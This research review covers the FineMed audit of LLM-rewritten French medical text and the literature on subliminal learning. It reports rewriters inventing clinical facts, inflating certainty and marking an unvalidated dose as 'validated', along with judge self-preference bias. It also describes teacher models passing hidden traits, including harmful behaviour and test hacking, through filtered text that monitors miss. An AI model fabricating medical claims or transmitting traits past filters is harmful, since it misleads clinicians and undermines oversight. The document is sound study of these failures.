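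The final DoctoBERT models were trained on such a mix from all three collections. The better of the two averages an F1 of 70.1 on DrBenchmark, compared with 69.2 for TransBERT-bio-fr, the strongest earlier model in the comparison. Huang and colleagues report no version trained without rewrites, so it is unknown how much the rewrites contributed at full scale.

### What the audit counted

The released collection of rewrites, FineMed-rephrased, has 13.6 million documents. The team drew 501 of them at random, 167 from each source collection, and gave each one to a judge together with its original. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, answered three yes-or-no questions about each pair. The number of pairs follows from the published percentages:

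| Flag | Share of pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 9.0% | 45 |
| Altered negation | 1.6% | 8 |
| Changed clinical relations | 3.6% | 18 |
| Any of the three | 10.4% | 52 |

The researchers then read all 45 pairs flagged for invented facts and report that most of the flags were right, without giving a number. Most of 45 is at least 23, so they confirmed inventions in between 4.6% and 9.0% of the sample. The other flags included harmless explanations of concepts already in the source, fictional details in blank form fields (which the prompt allows), and ambiguous cases.

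They report no human review of the 7 pairs that had only one of the other flags, or of the 449 pairs with no flag. The audit gives some evidence of the judge's precision but none of its recall. If 36 of the 45 flags were right and the judge finds 60% of all inventions, then 36 / 0.6 = 60 pairs contain inventions, or 12% of the 501. Reading 150 of the unflagged pairs would help a good deal. If none contained an invention, the judge probably missed inventions in at most about 2% of the unflagged pairs.

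One reader per pair may be too few to catch factual errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, found that individual annotators were likely to miss factual errors that an adjudicator later confirmed. It found the same pattern in an older dataset, where a language model had flagged errors that the original annotators had not marked.

A flag rate also depends on how the judge's instructions define an error. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a judge checked clinical notes against transcripts of 100 doctor-patient conversations. It flagged 35.2% of the content as hallucinated under literal criteria, but only 9.1% when the criteria accepted ordinary clinical rewording, such as "postprandial pain" for "pain after I eat". Human annotators flagged 10.4%.

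FineMed's 9.0% error rate likewise depends on the definition of an error, here a specific claim about the case that the source doesn't support. The rewriting prompt is stricter and forbids clarifications that the reviewers dismissed as harmless, so the error rate would be higher under the prompt's own rules.

Huang and colleagues describe two recurring failures. The model may invent a fluent clinical story when a thin or noisy page passes the gate, and it may turn a cautious statement into a confident one, which they call certainty inflation. In one case, the model reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline.

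The audit had no separate flag for certainty inflation, so it gives no rate for it. Medical text may be especially vulnerable because it contains so many hedges. Belem and colleagues counted 4.84 words such as "may" and "possible" per 100 words of radiology reports, compared with 1.54 in scientific findings. At the radiology rate, a 200-word text would contain about ten hedges. Even a rewriter that dropped one hedge in 50 would change the certainty of about 18% of such texts.

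### From the sample to the corpus

The 9.0% is an average over three equal samples, but the three collections are very unequal. FineWeb-2 supplied 11.9 million of the rewrites, FinePDFs 1.7 million and FineWiki only 26,100. Each collection is a separate stratum, so the rate for the whole corpus is a weighted average:

corpus rate = (11.9 × r_web + 1.7 × r_PDF + 0.026 × r_wiki) / 13.6

Here r_web, r_PDF and r_wiki are the shares of flagged pairs in the three samples. The team published only the total, and the same 45 flags could mean very different things:

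| Flags in FineWeb-2 | Flags in FinePDFs | Flags in FineWiki | Rate in the sample | Estimated rate in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 25 | 9.0% | 3.8% |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 25 | 15 | 5 | 9.0% | 14.2% |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 9.0% | 23.5% |

If inventions come mainly from thin pages, the true rate is probably above 9%. FineWeb-2 has the lowest average educational score of the three collections and a much lower density than FineWiki. But scanned PDFs and blank forms can also be poor sources, so this is only a guess. Publishing separate counts for the three collections would make an estimate possible.

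That estimate would still be fairly uncertain, because the 167 pairs from FineWeb-2 carry 87% of the weight. With 25 flags among them, the 95% interval for FineWeb-2 alone would run from about 10% to 21%. A sample proportional to the corpus would have included about 437 pairs from FineWeb-2 and perhaps one from FineWiki. Equal samples are better for comparing the collections, but the team doesn't report that comparison.

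The weights also depend on what is being estimated. The formula estimates the share of documents with an invented fact. Rewritten PDFs would need more weight in an estimate of the share of training text that comes from unreliable documents, because they are longer than rewritten web pages and make up more than a third of the words.

### A judge from the rewriter's family

The rewriter and the audit's judge both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. If models judge text from their own family more leniently, the judge may have missed some invented content that a model from another family would have caught.

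Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured this preference in four open-weight families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Models from each family compared answers from all four in pairs, but no model judged its own answers. For each family, the researchers calculated

lift = support from the same family's judge − average support from the other judges

Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a lift of 7.6 points. The other families had lifts of 3.4 to 8.4 points. The Qwen judge's support for Qwen was 16 points higher than its support for other families, but part of that gap exists because Qwen's answers were better. Accounting for human verdicts on the answers did not reduce the effect. Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict, and this was closely associated with the preference.

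FineMed's judge didn't choose between two texts, however. It answered yes-or-no questions about one rewrite at a time, a format that Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested directly. They looked at criteria that a text had failed and counted how often a judge wrongly passed it. They then divided the judge's rate for its relatives by its rate for unrelated models, so that 1 means no preference. For three Qwen3 judges, the ratios were:

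- 1.04 to 1.18 for following instructions
- 1.15 to 1.41 for program code
- 1.00 to 1.06 for medical advice.

The medical figures may be too low, because the reference was a majority vote of five models, including a Qwen model. The study also found that judges are more lenient towards their own text when a criterion describes a fault, and all three of the audit's questions describe faults.

Not every judge favors its own model family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was 2.78% harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

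A preference of this size would change the audit's result only a little. Suppose 50 of the 501 rewrites contain an invention and an unrelated judge would miss 10 of them. A Qwen judge would miss about 12 at a ratio of 1.18 and about 14 at 1.41. It would then correctly flag 38 or 36 rewrites instead of 40, and the measured rate would be 7.6% or 7.2% instead of 8.0%. The unknown split between the three collections could affect the result far more.

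The human review doesn't protect against this bias, because it can remove false alarms but can't recover missed inventions. Models from one family also tend to share more errors than unrelated models do. The team could test for both problems with little extra work by running Intellect-3, which it had already used as a judge, on the same 501 pairs.

### How a forum thread became a drug information sheet

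Huang and colleagues print two rewrites in full as examples. One starts from a French forum thread in which a woman with bronchitis asks about essential oils and gets a reply from someone who appears to work for a shop that sells them. The model rewrote the thread as a drug information sheet for pharmacists. According to their caption, the rewrite keeps the essential oils and adds Latin plant names and a pharmacological style, "expanding source terms without adding clinical facts".

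A line-by-line reading of the two published texts leads to a less favourable conclusion. This reading is not a finding of the researchers, and the quotations are translations:

| Forum thread | Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Her cold has turned into bronchitis, and she often has it | "recent cold having developed into chronic bronchitis" | A new episode becomes the start of a chronic illness |
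| She thinks she has read that eucalyptus clears secretions | "Mechanism of action: evacuation of bronchial secretions" | A vague memory becomes pharmacology |
| Eucalyptus "can therefore have a favourable role" in dry coughs | "Secondary indication: dry cough" | A possible benefit becomes an indication |
| "HV Calophylle", where HV stands for vegetable oil | "essential oil of calophyllum" | One product becomes another |
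| "Given that I have no pain" | "absence of chest pain" | A general remark becomes a specific finding |
| "That seems entirely conceivable to me" | "Validated dosage change" | An opinion becomes an approval |
| 30 drops of ravintsara oil instead of 15 of black pepper | The same amounts | Nothing |

"No chest pain" follows logically from "no pain", but the rewrite puts it under a heading for the patient's medical history, as though a clinician had asked about her chest. It also omits the reason for the remark, which was that without pain she might not need the black pepper oil.

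The "validated" change is more serious. Nobody in the thread validated anything, and the person who found the substitution conceivable had just recommended the shop's own blend. The rewrite also separates the substitution from its recipe. The black pepper was in the shop's blend, but the only recipe in the rewrite comes from a book, has no black pepper and already contains ravintsara, so a pharmacist couldn't carry out the instruction as written.

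The Latin names are a smaller problem. They may well be correct, but the prompt forbids synonyms and clarifications that aren't in the source. The model also kept the woman's username as the patient's name.

The other published example has similar problems, although according to its caption the rewrite preserves the medical content. The rewriter turns a parent's account, written in the voice of a newborn with a heart defect, into a specialist's note. It changes "tubes everywhere" to intubation and venous lines, and adds "strict bed rest", which the source doesn't mention.

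Two examples can't establish an error rate, and we don't know whether the audit's judge would have flagged either one. But they suggest that the researchers are fairly lenient about what counts as an invented fact, which matters because the same team decided which of the judge's flags were genuine.

For DoctoBERT, such errors may do little harm. An encoder can learn from the rewritten thread that ravintsara is a remedy and bronchitis a disease, whether or not anyone validated the dose. DrBenchmark's tasks mostly test this kind of recognition. Doctolib's private test on clinical notes is more relevant to these errors, because its labels include negation and uncertainty. The longer-context DoctoBERT model scored highest on that test, with an F1 of 79.4 against 79.0 for the best earlier model, but the team doesn't report separate scores for negation and uncertainty. The errors would matter more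 for a model trained to write medical answers, since it could learn the statements themselves. The team hasn't tested the corpus for that use.

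## Subliminal learning: traits that pass through filtered text

A reader can spot an invented diagnosis by comparing a rewrite with its source, but some traits of the model that wrote the text leave no visible sign in it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025), later published in *Nature*, showed that a language model can acquire another model's preferences from text unrelated to them. The teacher is the model that writes the training text, and the student, which is trained on that text, is often a fresh copy of the same model.

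### A love of owls in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher a standing instruction to love owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest, without showing it the instruction. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than a copy that had not been fine-tuned.

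Program code also transmitted preferences. A teacher model trained to behave harmfully passed this on through worked mathematics solutions and numbers, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations. *Beyond Owls* (2026) finds the same effect for skills, such as counting letters, and for a tendency to hack in a simulated task, but reports that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up.

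The original experiments found the effect less consistently in open-weight models than in OpenAI's models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's team found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. But the effect can be large where it occurs. When Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the cat experiment with the same model in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, the share of answers naming cats rose from 2.0% to an average of 67.7% over six runs.

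Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and the student to share a starting model.

### Why imitation carries other traits along

The team also proved a theorem that helps to explain this condition. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's outputs on the training prompts then shift by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. A student with the original parameters takes one small step towards imitating those outputs. Its own change is

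δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

δ · Δ = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative, and is positive whenever the trait affected the outputs at all. If the teacher's change came from a small training step that made it favour owls, the student's step also pushes it towards owls.

A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this happens. Both start at 0, the model's visible output is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Training raises the teacher's b to 1, so its visible output is 1. A student that imitates only the visible output adjusts both parameters equally and ends with 0.5 in each. It then matches the teacher's output and has half the teacher's preference for owls. A student that is a different model might have a visible output of a − b. Imitating the teacher would then raise its a to 0.5 and lower its b to −0.5, reducing its preference for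 owls.

Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. According to Blank and colleagues, the student learned only from three extra teacher outputs that don't stand for any digit. It still classified more than 50% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees the direction of the first training step near the shared starting point, but not of later steps. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher kept its original parameters and was given an extra instruction.

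Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for how a teacher instructed to have a preference passes it to a student. They found that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift in the student. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost no preference passed on. The shift affects number choices in ways specific to that model, which would explain why a different model doesn't pick up the preference.

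### What a content filter misses

Cloud and colleagues asked language models to detect the trait in the training data, either by classifying the texts or by learning from examples in a prompt, but neither method worked reliably. Blank and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for any numbers associated with cats, including 9 for a cat's nine lives and character codes that spell "cat". The student model still picked up the preference for cats from the lists that passed.

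A filter that detects a topic can't remove a trait that the text doesn't mention. Lowering its threshold to raise recall, which helped in Deep Ignorance, wouldn't solve this, because there is no reason to expect texts that carry the trait to score higher than others.

Some of the signal can also be measured from how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies as in a biased teacher's lists. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in larger OLMo models. A team that has an unbiased copy of the teacher could compare the two models' number frequencies. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead tries to put the hidden effect into words.

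### Faithful paraphrases

A rewriter has less freedom than a model that makes up numbers, because the source determines most of the content, but it can still vary the wording. On the kettle page, it could change "fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water" to "pour in vinegar and water in equal amounts", and readers would accept either.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether such choices are enough. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A judge rated each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the team kept only those above 0.95 and removed words connected with the animal. It then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases. For two animals, it repeated the experiment with sentences hostile to the animal. The gains, in percentage points, are relative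 to a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction:

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

The student's preference for dolphins rose after it trained on sentences that insulted them. When it trained instead on paraphrases of the same insults by a teacher without the instruction, its preference barely changed, from 31.8% to 34.4%, so frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain the result.

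The source text seems to weaken the effect. The preference for owls rose 48 points after training on numbers but did not rise significantly after training on paraphrases. The comparison isn't exact, and Gisler and colleagues suggest that using only 1,000 distinct sentences may have limited the transfer.

A second judge rejected about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. In the hostile sets, it found a few softened claims, such as "brutal predators" turned into "fierce hunters", but these made up at most 0.3% of the accepted texts. The researchers did not have people systematically check fidelity, and they don't rule out subtle differences in meaning. The teachers did differ in wording. The eagle-loving teacher used "countless" 24 times and "decide" 29 times, while the neutral teacher used each word once. Neither word is obviously connected with eagles, and because each sentence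 was paraphrased several times, one unusual choice can recur many times.

Subliminal learning has also been found in an open-weight model. Blank and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to love tigers and had it paraphrase a set of instructions and answers. Another copy of the model acquired the preference from the paraphrases, even after they had been strictly filtered.

### Small adapters and large datasets

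Most of the open-weight experiments train the student with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small adapter whose size depends on its rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the standing instruction it had seen in training, but in only 12.9% without it. They call subliminal learning a fragile artefact of LoRA.

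Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. They tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter rank and found that transfer declined steadily as rank increased. Trained on 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one with all parameters trained. Other methods that restrict how far a student can move from its starting point also strengthened transfer.

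More data had the same effect. Full training needed far more distinct examples than a small adapter did, and repeating a small dataset did not make up for the shortage. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with full training, in a model with 160 million parameters. If a small test with full training shows no transfer, that is therefore only weak evidence that a rewriting project will avoid it, because the project may produce millions of distinct texts.

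### Transfer to other models

Blank's experiments with numbers compare a shared starting model with other pairings directly:

| Teacher and student | Change in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B to a copy of itself | +65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to four other sizes of Qwen2.5 | −3.7 to +0.7 |
| Between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, in both directions | −5.8 to +1.3 |

The other Qwen2.5 models have the same developer and family name, but this made no measurable difference. Each size has its own parameters and pretraining run.

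Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects with many more training runs. They counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and measured the typical gain in those runs:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
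| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore pass between models that don't share a starting point, but the transfer is usually small, although the largest gain between Pythia and OLMo was 18.9 points. These are small models with deliberately implanted preferences, and the medians leave out all the runs that failed to beat the controls.

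The clearest transfer between model families comes from freely written text. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used ordinary-looking text to pass on positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism and the United Kingdom. Feng and colleagues report that later work found traces of these preferences in such data, which people and language models could often identify by reading it. So at least some of this transfer may be an ordinary filtering failure, in which a judge missed relevant content.

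A model can also pass on a bias without writing any text. Feng and colleagues studied a method in which a biased model only selects examples from existing data, and Tang and colleagues cite evidence that this can transmit the bias between model families. That method's selection rule, unlike a rubric for educational quality, deliberately favours examples that fit the bias. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a judge's scores can transmit a trait during reinforcement learning, but it didn't detect transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the one being trained. Apertus used a judge of this kind, a Qwen model, to score answers.

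### Choosing a rewriter

It matters in practice whether the rewriter and the model to be trained come from the same pretrained model. A new model trained from random weights, like those Niklaus and colleagues trained, shares no pretrained model with its rewriter, even if both have the same family name. On this evidence, a team training such a model has little reason to avoid rewriters from any particular family.

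The risk is greater when a team continues training an existing model on text from one of its own variants, such as Llama 3.1 8B on rewrites by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also depends on how the rewriter has changed since the two models had the same weights. Reinforcement learning, an assigned persona or fine-tuning by an unknown party could each have given the rewriter a new trait to pass on, while an identical copy with no special instruction has none. If two rewriters are equally good, the one from a different pretrained model is safer in this respect.

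The evidence for this advice is fairly strong for lists of numbers and thin for rewriting. The paraphrase experiments used one closed and one open-weight model, with animal preferences as the trait. Gisler and colleagues didn't test whether faithful paraphrases transmit preferences between different models. None of these experiments involved pretraining a new model on rewritten web pages, or mixing rewrites with original text as the large projects do.

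Differences in quality between rewriters are much better established than the risk of subliminal learning, which nobody has measured in pretraining. In FineMed's small-scale test, the choice of rewriter determined whether an encoder trained on the rewrites was better or worse than one trained on the original pages. It would make little sense to accept a much worse rewriter to avoid an unmeasured risk.

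Gisler and colleagues also suggest a less demanding precaution, which is to test the rewriter itself for unwanted traits. A team can then train one copy of its model on the rewrites and another on the original pages, and compare their behaviour. Direct questions aren't enough for this comparison, because Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in short stories and other everyday answers.
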